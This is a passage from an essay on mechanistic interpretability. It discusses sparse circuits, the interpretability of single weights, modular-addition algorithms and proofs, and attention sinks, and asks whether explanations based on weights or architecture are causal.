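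Another circuit decides whether to close a list in the code with "]" or "]]". A unit detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over the preceding text. A second head treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Suppose the signal is 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for every other token, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list is 30 tokens long, its average is 2/30, or about 0.07, and the model will close it with "]" instead of "]]".

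Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it when they tested long lists. It occurred in the isolated circuit, the full model and ordinary models of similar ability. The averaging explains why the failure isn't limited to particular lists, because more tokens always dilute a fixed number of brackets. This explanation seems to be as good as the one for "keep in bay", and its prediction held on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

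However, the researchers found the circuits by ablation, not by reading weights alone, and checked their descriptions of individual units by patching, which took about a day of work per circuit. They hope others can eventually start from the connections. The four main parts of the circuit for quotation marks have only 41 connections in total, including those this task doesn't use, so someone could plausibly trace them all.

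### What is one weight for?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask whether people can understand single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, run the model on a large amount of text and record where its predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "when the next token is a number between 200 and 210". The researchers then test the rules.

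Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves a rise of 0.008, those positions account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A rule must score at least 75% and apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would account for the weight's whole effect without showing where the weight matters.

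The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models and required the rules to keep working on new text. Most of the weights failed this test in every model. About 15% passed in the sparse model that Gao and colleagues had trained, just under 10% in another sparse model, and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

A rule of this kind specifies when a weight matters, but not what it does. A weight is interpretable in this sense if we can say where removing it would make a difference. The test consists entirely of ablations on text, so although the method explains weights, it is about as causal as patching.

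### Which inputs occur

The weights determine what a network would do with any input, but not which inputs it will receive. Suppose the two-unit network receives only positive numbers. Then h2 contributes nothing, and "it returns its input" describes everything the network does in use. Nobody could find this out from the four weights alone, because they would be the same if half the inputs were negative.

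A claim proved from the weights covers inputs that nobody expected, which is an advantage for guarantees. But the weights alone don't show which inputs occur, and this is a disadvantage for someone who wants to know what the weights are for. Two subcomponents may interact strongly and never be active in the same text. When Braun and colleagues compare what different heads read and write, they count each direction according to how much the activations vary along it, because they aren't interested in similarity along directions that never occur. Naming what is found in the weights also requires data. For example, the eigenvector for the top stroke of a 5 is a list of numbers, and someone has to display it as an image to recognize the stroke.

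### Larger models

According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers in the 1990s extracted rules or decision trees from the weights, often after pruning the network, but this became impractical when it produced too many rules for anyone to read. Sparse training and parameter decomposition are attempts to overcome this limit, and they have made some progress.

As of October 2026, the most complete accounts of weights were still of small networks, including the ones trained on modular addition, where researchers have turned such accounts into proofs. The decomposition with 67 million parameters is a big step up from the toy networks of early 2025, but the largest networks have trillions of parameters. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their models readable, and they think sparse models are too inefficient to ever match the most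 capable ones. To get around this, they have begun to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two at every layer, but they call the results preliminary.

Attention heads factorise in the same way in transformers of any size, so what a head writes from a given position doesn't depend on which word is attending to it. (In many recent models, the matrix that decides where a head attends is different for each distance between the two words.) But beyond the first layer, the state at a position contains both the word's embedding and whatever earlier layers have added, including the results of MLP layers, which no table of word pairs can list. An MLP layer after the head can also combine "keep" with "in" and lower the score of "bay". Elhage and colleagues suspected that larger models still make such errors to some extent, partly hidden by other effects, but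 had not investigated this.

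## Modular addition explained in four ways

Modular addition works like a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b mod p is the remainder when we divide a + b by p. Small networks that learn this task have become a standard test case in interpretability. Researchers have explained their behaviour by ablation, by analysing the weights and by reasoning from the training objective. They have also begun to explain it by proof, using a method first tried on a different task.

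### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model takes two numbers, a and b, and scores each possible answer c from 0 to 112. They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

We can follow the method by hand with p = 7. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly round a circle, and let w be the angle between neighbours, which is 360°/7 or about 51.4°. The network then takes three steps:

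1. It represents a by the coordinates of its point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. It combines these into the coordinates for the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Seven steps make a full turn, so the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b modulo 7.

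If a is 3 and b is 5, the correct answer is 1. Its neighbours on the circle, 0 and 2, score 0.62, which is close to the correct answer's score. The network therefore repeats the calculation on other circles and adds the scores. On the circle with *frequency* k, each number is k steps further round than the one before.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 added | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
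| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The waves all peak together only at the correct answer. There are three frequencies to choose from when p is 7, because k and 7 − k give the same cosines, and 56 when p is 113.

### Ablating frequencies

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To test this, they recorded its scores for all 12,769 pairs of numbers (a, b) and used a Fourier transform to rewrite the scores as a sum of waves in a and b. They set the waves of one frequency at a time to zero and measured the loss. Removing any of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, from about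 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

These ablations change the final scores, so they show which waves the network's accuracy depends on, but not which internal values produce those waves. Nanda and colleagues also tested the 512 units of the network's MLP layer. They found ten directions in the activations of these units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them alone raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

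A frequency is an unusual sort of cause because a single run contains only numbers, and a number belongs to a wave only in relation to the results of other runs. The researchers therefore needed the scores from every run before they could calculate how much to subtract from any one of them. The test on the MLP layer did not require the other runs' scores, but only because the researchers had already found the ten directions in the weights.

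*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) uses a separate method to confirm that the account meets a set of formal conditions for a valid interpretation. But when the paper sorts the intermediate values into simple groups, the results suggest that the account doesn't capture all of the network's behaviour.

Nanda and colleagues also used ablations to explain a sudden improvement during training. The network was trained on only 30% of the pairs, and it soon got all of these right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%, which is called *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes this made no difference, because the network was memorising. Over the next 8,000 passes it reduced performance more and more,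 although accuracy on unseen pairs had not yet improved. The network was therefore building the general method long before the sudden rise, which came when weight decay removed what it had memorised. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this kind of measurement.

### Finding the waves in the weights

Anyone with the weights can find the waves without running the network. The embedding matrix has 128 numbers for each of the 113 inputs. After a Fourier transform, only six of the 56 frequencies have a noticeable size. The network relies on five of them, but its later parts hardly use the sixth, so the embedding alone doesn't show which frequencies matter. The weights that turn MLP activations into scores contain only those five. Ten directions reproduce these weights with an error of less than 0.55% of their size.

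We can read from the weights how the network represents the numbers and how it scores the answers. The step between is harder to read because it passes through ReLUs, so even this famous example of reverse engineering relied partly on observation. Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every pair of numbers and found that the activations along the ten directions closely matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

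Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can carry out the middle step in two ways. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to give every position equal weight. Both kinds often placed the numbers on circles. The networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the *clock* algorithm, which multiplies coordinates as described above. Those with fixed attention used the *pizza* algorithm, which averages the two points.

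A 12-hour clock shows how averaging can work. The point halfway between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. The point halfway between 2 and 6 lies in the same direction, but closer to the centre. 10 and 10 also add up to 8 modulo 12, and their halfway point is 10, directly opposite 4. All pairs that add up to 8 modulo 12 have their halfway points on the line through 4 and 10. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the halfway point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which it computes with ReLUs as the two-unit network does.

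The numbers 1 and 7 also add up to 8, but they are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. The formula for the scores shows the problem:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is 0.87 for 3 + 5, 0.5 for 2 + 6, and zero for 1 + 7, so all possible answers to 1 + 7 get the same score.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by editing the embeddings to leave only one circle. With equal attention, the network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, and it got only 32.8% of all pairs right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. With ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on a − b, and three circles were enough for 100%.

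The architecture explains part of this. With equal attention, everything before the ReLU layer is the sum of a term computed from a and a term computed from b, so the network can't multiply the two there, whatever its weights. Zhong and colleagues also prove that any such sum that consists of these waves and treats a and b alike must contain the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Ablation can reveal which pairs fail on a single circle, but this proof explains why they had to fail, much like an explanation by constraint.

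### One algorithm or two?

Two studies from 2025 dispute the division into clocks and pizzas. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, along with many of their own. They grouped the MLP units by frequency and examined the values entering each group's ReLUs. These values would form a circle if the network had already added the angles, and would fill a disc if it had averaged the points. They filled a disc in both the supposed clocks and the supposed pizzas, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

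The scores had been a reason to doubt the common account, since they depended strongly on a − b in one of the original networks and much less in the other. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, had found that scores can be misleading. In a network with equal attention, where the pizza formula ought to fit best, the clock formula fitted the scores better (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Most of the network's units also carried a weaker wave at double their main frequency. Doubling brings opposite points together. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 become 2 and 14, which are the same point. The weaker waves therefore help with the pairs on which averaging fails, and the total looks like the output of a clock. This makes the common account more plausible, but it doesn't show that every network with ordinary attention works this way.

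*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes what all these networks have in common at a higher level and compares it to the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the answer. In the example with p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only the correct answer, 1, gets a positive score from both.

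At this level, the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out one algorithm, even if both exist. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how much detail we include. The waves also appear outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

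### Why waves at all?

A network could also solve the task without neat waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use a theorem about the *margin* to explain why training tends to produce them. For each pair (a, b), the network scores the correct answer above the best wrong answer by some amount, and the margin is the smallest such gap over all pairs. Since scaling up the weights scales up every gap, we have to compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

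The theorem makes these assumptions:

- p is a prime greater than 2, and the margin covers all p² pairs.
- The network has one hidden layer with at least 4(p − 1) units and no added constants.
- Each unit has a weight u for each value of a, a weight v for each value of b and an output weight w for each answer c. It contributes (u_a + v_b)²·w_c to the score of c.
- To measure the size of the weights, we take the length of each unit's full list of weights, cube it, add up the results for all units and take the cube root. This is the *L₂,₃ norm*.

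If this norm is at most 1, the largest possible margin is √(2/27)/(√p·(p − 1)). In any network that achieves it, each active unit's three lists of weights are cosine waves of the same frequency, and the shift of the output wave is the sum of the other two shifts. Together, the active units use every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Units specialise because splitting their waves between frequencies reduces their average contribution to the correct answer's lead. Once a unit's shifts match, that contribution is proportional to the sum, over its frequencies, of the product of its three waves' heights. If all three heights are 1 at a single frequency, the sum is 1. If we split each wave equally between two frequencies without changing the length of the list, each height falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The product at each frequency is then about 0.35, so the sum falls to about 0.71.

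Splitting *between* units has the opposite effect. Doubling a unit's weights multiplies both its output and the cube of its size by eight. A fixed total size therefore allows a fixed total output, which the units can share among the frequencies. In the example with p = 7, using one frequency gives a lead of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. Sharing the output equally between two frequencies gives (2 − 0.40)/2 = 0.80, and sharing it equally among all three gives (3 + 0.50)/3 = 1.17.

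An earlier theorem shows that if training penalises large weights and we make the penalty ever weaker, the weights that minimise the total loss approach the largest possible margin. The theorem doesn't show that training finds those weights, so Morwani and colleagues also trained networks of this form, with a penalty based on the same norm. The networks' margins approached the predicted maximum, and each unit had a single frequency.

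Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that answers every pair correctly without such units, but with a smaller margin. Because this alternative exists, it makes sense to ask why the trained network uses its method rather than another. We can't answer that question by patching the trained network, because the alternative has different weights.

The theorem explains an idealised network and makes waves unsurprising in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. That transformer had ReLUs instead of squares, was trained with ordinary weight decay on only 30% of the data, and used 5 of the 56 frequencies, where the theorem requires all of them. Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty, and found that its units were close to having a single frequency, but not exactly. Because the theorem assumes all the data, it doesn't explain why the transformer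 got unseen pairs right. Another reason for caution is that only about a third of the one-layer transformers trained by Zhong and colleagues had clean circular embeddings.

A different theorem helps explain the small number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues assume that a network's frequencies are random and equally weighted. By their formula, with a modulus of 113, four frequencies are enough for at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 10% below the correct one. With a modulus of a million, twelve are enough. They found that the number of frequencies does grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus in networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer.

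Neither theorem explains why the transformer used frequency 14 and not 15. When p is prime, we can turn any frequency into any other by multiplying all the numbers by a constant modulo p, which leaves every sum correct, so no frequency suits the task better than another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice to the random starting weights, at least in a simple two-layer network. This is an ordinary causal explanation based on the network's history. Barez and colleagues describe a similar explanation of grokking, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. That explanation correctly predicted that a network could lose the general solution as well as gain it.

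### Proving that a network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of the weights to prove how accurate a network must be. They began with a simpler task than modular addition, in which the network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to an average accuracy of 99.92%.

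These networks attend to large numbers and copy them. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 11, 11, 11 and 12, the head therefore puts 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of its attention on 12. When the gap is wider, nearly all of the attention goes to the largest number.

Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, proves its exact accuracy but explains nothing. A shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only inputs with up to three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the worst-case order. Even shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

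| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check up to three different numbers at a time | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Avoid checking every such group of three | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct route to the output | 61.0% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding of the network. They also found signs that a more faithful understanding gives a better guarantee for a proof of the same length.

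The proof that checks three numbers at a time is a partial answer to the sceptic who thinks that a proof only gives a reason to believe something. That proof is short because it uses facts about how the network works, and we would cite the same facts to explain the network's accuracy. The sceptic is still right about the proof that runs every input.

The network may make far fewer mistakes than the guarantee of 61% allows. A description of the main mechanism leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and the proof has to assume that they all combine against the correct answer. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values. The adversary that Braun and colleagues used on a language model searches for such values but may miss the worst ones, whereas a proof has to cover them all. Gross and colleagues consider the build-up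 of these small errors a key obstacle to short proofs.

Yip and colleagues applied the approach to modular addition, to explain the step that earlier researchers had treated as a black box. They studied networks with equal attention, in which the MLP layer has to turn the direction of the halfway point into the direction of the sum by doubling its angle. Each unit responds to one input angle φ, and its output weights are a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. If there were a unit for every possible angle, their total contribution to the score of c would be an integral. With the frequency and w combined into one number k, it is:

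∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. A real layer has a limited number of units, so it only approximates the integral, the way a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve, with each unit providing one rectangle.

A short calculation limits the error for every choice of a, b and c. The relevant curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so within each rectangle it stays close to the rectangle's height. If N units are evenly spaced, the total error is at most 2π²/N, or about 0.2 for 100 units. The calculation requires only the angles and widths of the rectangles, which come from the weights.

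The units in a trained network are not evenly spaced. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the proof shows that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Running every input showed that the real error was only 3% to 5%. The proof's bound is far from tight, partly because it can't account for errors that cancel. The proof also covers only the MLP layer and doesn't establish the accuracy of the whole network. But computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of units plus p, rather than a separate calculation for each of the p² pairs. The researchers trained 151 such networks, and in 100 of them every unit's input and output had matching main frequencies, as the explanation requires.

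The explanations in the table below come from studies of several networks. The ablations, the explanations based on the weights and the proofs are all about trained networks, while the explanation based on the training objective compares possible sets of weights, including ones that training didn't produce.

| Explanation | Question | Held fixed | Varied | Could patching or ablation have answered it? |
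|---|---|---|---|---|
| By ablation (Nanda and colleagues) | Which frequencies does the network's accuracy depend on? | Weights | Activations and scores | Yes |
| From the weights (Nanda and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues) | How does the network represent numbers and score answers, and why does averaging fail on opposite pairs? | Architecture and weights; for opposite pairs, only the architecture and the circular embedding | The inputs; for opposite pairs, also the other weights | Partly: it can confirm which waves matter and reveal which pairs fail, but not why they must fail |
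| From the training objective (Morwani and colleagues) | Why waves and not another correct method? | Task, architecture and total size of the weights | The weights, over all possible values | No: the other methods aren't in the finished network |
| By proof (Gross and colleagues; Yip and colleagues) | What accuracy or error can we guarantee on every input? | Weights | The inputs, with unexplained parts at their worst | No: a sample of ablations gives an estimate, and a guarantee has to cover every case |

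## Does editing weights or retraining make these explanations causal?

Patching couldn't answer some of the questions about modular addition because it leaves so much of the network unchanged. If we treat a network as a causal model, the activations are the variables, and the weights and architecture are part of the functions that compute them. Patching an activation replaces its function with a constant and keeps every other function the same. Researchers therefore learn only how activations matter in a network with these weights and this architecture, however many patches they try.

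A defender of the causal view can reply that patching is only one kind of intervention. Researchers can also edit a weight, or change the architecture and retrain the network. If these count as interventions too, explanations based on weights or architecture may be as causal as any others.

### Changing a function

Geiger and colleagues allow for such changes. In *Causal Abstraction*, a *hard* intervention replaces a function with a constant, and a *soft* intervention can replace it with any function. An *interventional* is any operation that turns one causal model into another with the same variables, and only an interventional can make the new function depend on the old one. In the paper's circuit for comparing two pairs of objects, B2 is 1 when its two inputs are equal. An interventional could make B2 equal to 1 only when both inputs are 1, or make it depend on all four of the circuit's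 inputs.

The two-unit network that computes the absolute value of x shows the difference. Its output function is y = h1 + h2.

| Change to the output function | Kind | y when x = 3 | y when x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 2 |
| Always return −2 | Hard | −2 | −2 |
| Return h1 − h2 | Soft | 3 | −2 |
| Reverse the sign of whatever the old function returns | Interventional | −3 | −2 |

All three changes give the same output when x is −2, so a hard intervention is enough to answer a question about that run. The changes differ only when we compare several inputs. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) points out that hard interventions can't represent every change to how a system works. The third row is an example, since no constant equals 3 for one input and −2 for another.

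Changing the output weight on h2 from 1 to −1 also gives the third row. So the explanation of why y is never negative does describe what would happen under an intervention, if editing a weight counts as one.

Editing a weight seems to count as a causal intervention, because we can treat the weight as a variable. We can add a variable w to the model, give it the constant value 1 and write y = h1 + w·h2. The network still computes the same function, but editing the weight is now a hard intervention on w. We can do the same for the architecture, with a variable that records whether the hidden units apply ReLU or pass their input on unchanged. An intervention can't add a hidden unit, because it has to keep the same variables, but we could start with a spare unit whose weights are zero and switch it on. Whether something is a variable or part of a function is therefore partly our choice, so that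 distinction can't separate causal explanations from non-causal ones.

Geiger and colleagues follow Woodward in requiring only that a manipulation be possible in principle, so it doesn't matter that changing a large model's architecture and retraining it would be very expensive.

But some facts can't become variables. We can replace ReLU with another function, but we can't change the fact that max(0, z) is never negative. A variable for that fact would have only one possible value, so nobody could intervene on it.

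### What an edited weight changes

The usual reply to the causal side is that being able to change a fact that explains an outcome doesn't make the link between them causal. People could have built another bridge in Königsberg, but a theorem would still have linked the bridges to whether the walk was possible.

Rabiza takes this position on neural networks. He accepts that adding or removing hidden units changes which classes a small network can separate, but he thinks treating this dependence as causation would be misleading. He cites the philosopher Philippe Huneman's example of a food web, the network of which species eat which. Explaining an ecosystem's resilience by the web's layout is very different from tracing how a disturbance passes from one species to the next. Similarly, citing the number of units in a layer is different from tracing the effects of a patch.

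Rabiza adds that nobody has to intervene to know that a one-unit network would fail, because mathematical necessity supports the claim. This is true, but it concerns how we know what would happen. We also used arithmetic to work out what thousands of patches would do to the network that compares two pairs of objects, and their effects were still causal.

A better argument starts from what the edit changes. Suppose an engineer changes the output weight on h2 to −1 at noon, and the network next runs at one o'clock, on the input −2. The output is −2, and the edit helped to cause it. But the claim that the network never gives a negative output became false at noon, before anything ran. The engineer caused the stored weight to change, and arithmetic connects that weight to what the network would return for each input.

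A defender may say that this is normal for causes. A mechanic who removes a car's brake pads at noon makes it unsafe at noon, even if nobody drives it until one. The comparison is fair, and it is natural to say that the engineer made negative outputs possible. But the pads affect the car's safety because of the physics of friction, whereas the weight matters because of the arithmetic fact that 0 − 2 is less than 0.

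Woodward's condition of independent fixability also counts against the defender here. Once we fix the network's whole formula, we can't separately decide whether some input gives a negative output, so by that standard "y is never negative" isn't a further variable that the formula could affect. The output of a single run is different, because an experimenter can overwrite it and leave everything else in place.

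So I think the answer works for facts about all inputs. The wider interventions show that the explanation identifies what makes a difference, but they don't show that the difference is causal. Gijsbers's theory allows this, since it uses interventions to test for any kind of determination, causal or not.

### Is a retrained network the same network?

Unlike editing a weight, retraining usually changes every weight. One could object that researchers who change an architecture and train again have made a new network, with its own causal history, and compared it with the original rather than intervened on the original.

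Retraining compares different models, but the comparison can still be causal, just as a drug trial can be causal even though it compares different people. If researchers train several models that differ in one respect, they can find out what effect that difference has in models trained that way.

The objection does show that retraining measures two effects at once. Changing the architecture changes what the network computes from the same weights, and it also changes which weights training produces. The first effect follows from the formulas, but the second develops over the course of training and depends on the data. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that explaining how a system adapts to new tasks generally requires accounting for how it learns. The two effects are often hard to separate, but researchers have studied one case closely enough to distinguish them.

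### Attention sinks

Many attention heads attend heavily to the first token of a text, even when that token means very little. This pattern is called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have one.

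Part of the explanation is mathematical. A head turns scores into attention weights with a function called *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The weights therefore add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so even a head with nothing useful to add must attend to some token. In Llama 3 8B, the first token has much smaller values than the other tokens, so attending to it is fairly harmless.

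Suppose an attention head attends to three tokens with values of 0, 5 and 10, and gives them weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. It writes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The first token is a sink, and it affects the output by keeping the other weights small. Ablating the sink by setting its weight to zero doesn't reveal this effect, because the other two weights stay the same and the head still writes 0.7. Those weights now add up to only 0.1. If we rescale them to 0.6 and 0.4, so that they add up to 1 again, the head writes 3 + 4 = 7.

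The second ablation is closer to what happens in practice. Some programs save memory by discarding the oldest tokens of a long text, and softmax then divides all the attention among the rest. Other researchers found that performance collapses when the discarded tokens include the sink.

Both ablations show something about what the sink does in a run, but neither explains why it is needed. The first breaks the rule that the weights add up to 1, and the second leaves it in place. Researchers have to change the function and retrain the model to find out whether the rule matters.

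### Replacing softmax

Gu and colleagues did this with small language models of about 60 million parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into states and back. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. They also tried dividing the sigmoid's results by their total, so that the weights added up to 1 again.

| Attention | Do the weights add up to 1? | Heads with a sink | Loss on new text |
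|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid divided by the total | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The third row is the most informative because the sinks came back when the weights had to add up to 1, which shows that replacing softmax isn't enough to remove them. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to a plain sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. For the plain sigmoid, the weights were rescaled afterwards to measure each token's share.

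The rule doesn't make sinks inevitable. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept softmax and multiplied each head's output by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's state. When the gate is close to 0, the head writes almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. Qiu and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any one token.

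| Gate | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| A separate gate for each number in a head's output | 4.8% |
| One gate for each head | 7.3% |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% |
| Separate gates, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

A gate that can't go below 0.5 can halve a head's output but can't switch it off. The sink was almost as strong with such gates as with no gates, which is good evidence that heads use sinks to write nothing. The most effective gates were nearly closed most of the time, with an average value of 0.12. The models with these gates also predicted text better, and Qiu and colleagues report that the Qwen3-Next models use this kind of gate.

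### How training chooses the token

The architecture also doesn't determine which token becomes the sink. Gu and colleagues kept softmax and changed how they trained their 60-million-parameter models. In their standard set-up, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. No sinks appeared with much less data and the same number of steps, so a network can have softmax without sinks. Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the share of heads with a sink from 18.2% to 41.1%.

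The position of the sink depended on the data. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, 14.1% of heads had a sink on the second token and 2.0% on the first. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that position.

They also gave each head an extra position to attend to, with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. About 73% of heads then had a sink on the extra position, and none had one on the first token. When the fixed value was large instead of zero, the sinks mostly went back to the first token. These are ordinary causal results, since softmax was the same in every model and the differences came from what happened in training or from a small addition to the heads.

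The architecture can rule out a sink on certain inputs, however. Gu and colleagues gave trained models a single token repeated many times. The sinks disappeared in Mistral 7B and two Llama models, but 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL still had one. In Mistral and Llama, information about position affects only how strongly tokens attend to one another. The first token can attend only to itself, and every later token takes an average of identical values, which gives the same result. All the tokens, including the first, therefore have the same state after every layer, whatever weights training produced. GPT-2 adds information about position to each token's state, so its tokens differ from the start.

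### A proof that some models need a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that a model with softmax attention can't do one kind of task without an attention sink. The model reads an opening token with no content, then other tokens, one of which is a *trigger*. At the trigger, it must output the average of all the tokens so far except the opening one. Everywhere else it must output zero.

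With a single head, we can follow the main idea in three steps:

1. The opening token can attend only to itself. Its output must be zero, so the head writes nothing from it.
2. If the second token isn't the trigger, let it put a weight of w on the opening token and 1 − w on itself. The output is then 1 − w times whatever the head writes from the second token. Since this must be zero, either w is 1 or the head writes nothing from that token.
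3. The head can't write nothing from it, because if the trigger comes third, the second token has to be part of the average. So w is 1.

Adding a token can only lower the weights on the others. Ran-Milo uses this to reduce the case of longer texts, where the contributions of two tokens might be expected to cancel out, to the case of short ones. If we allow small errors in the output, w has to be close to 1 instead of exactly 1.

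The proof works for softmax and any other kind of attention whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, as long as adding a token never raises the weight on another. With ReLU attention, where all the weights can be zero, a model can do the task perfectly without attending to the opening token. When Ran-Milo trained small models on texts of 16 tokens, the softmax models developed strong sinks and the ReLU models didn't.

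For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head put almost no attention on the opening token. The task is also artificial, though some heads in real models seem to do something similar. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening token. Another, in Llama 2 7B, is active on code but has a sink on ordinary prose.

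Ran-Milo concludes that the fundamental cause of attention sinks is softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to one, not the task or the training process. That goes too far, because the proof assumes that the model performs the task, which it does only because training succeeded. Without that assumption, softmax allows a head to spread its attention evenly. Ran-Milo also accepts that models with gates don't have sinks.

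Another reason the proof can't be the whole explanation is that it derives the sink from the model's success, but in a trained model the sink is part of what makes success possible. The proof does explain why every successful model of this kind has a sink. Training pushes a model towards success, so training that succeeds has to produce a sink.

The full explanation of a sink in a language model therefore needs both mathematics and the history of training. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head without a gate can write nothing only if its attention goes where there is almost nothing to read. This mathematical constraint helps explain why experiments without a gate kept producing sinks somewhere. Training on particular data explains why the model learned to switch some heads off and why it uses the first token to do so.

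### Beyond patching, and beyond any intervention

Some facts in these explanations are easier to change than others. In the table, an "ordinary run" is one in which nobody overwrites an activation.

| Claim | What would make it false |
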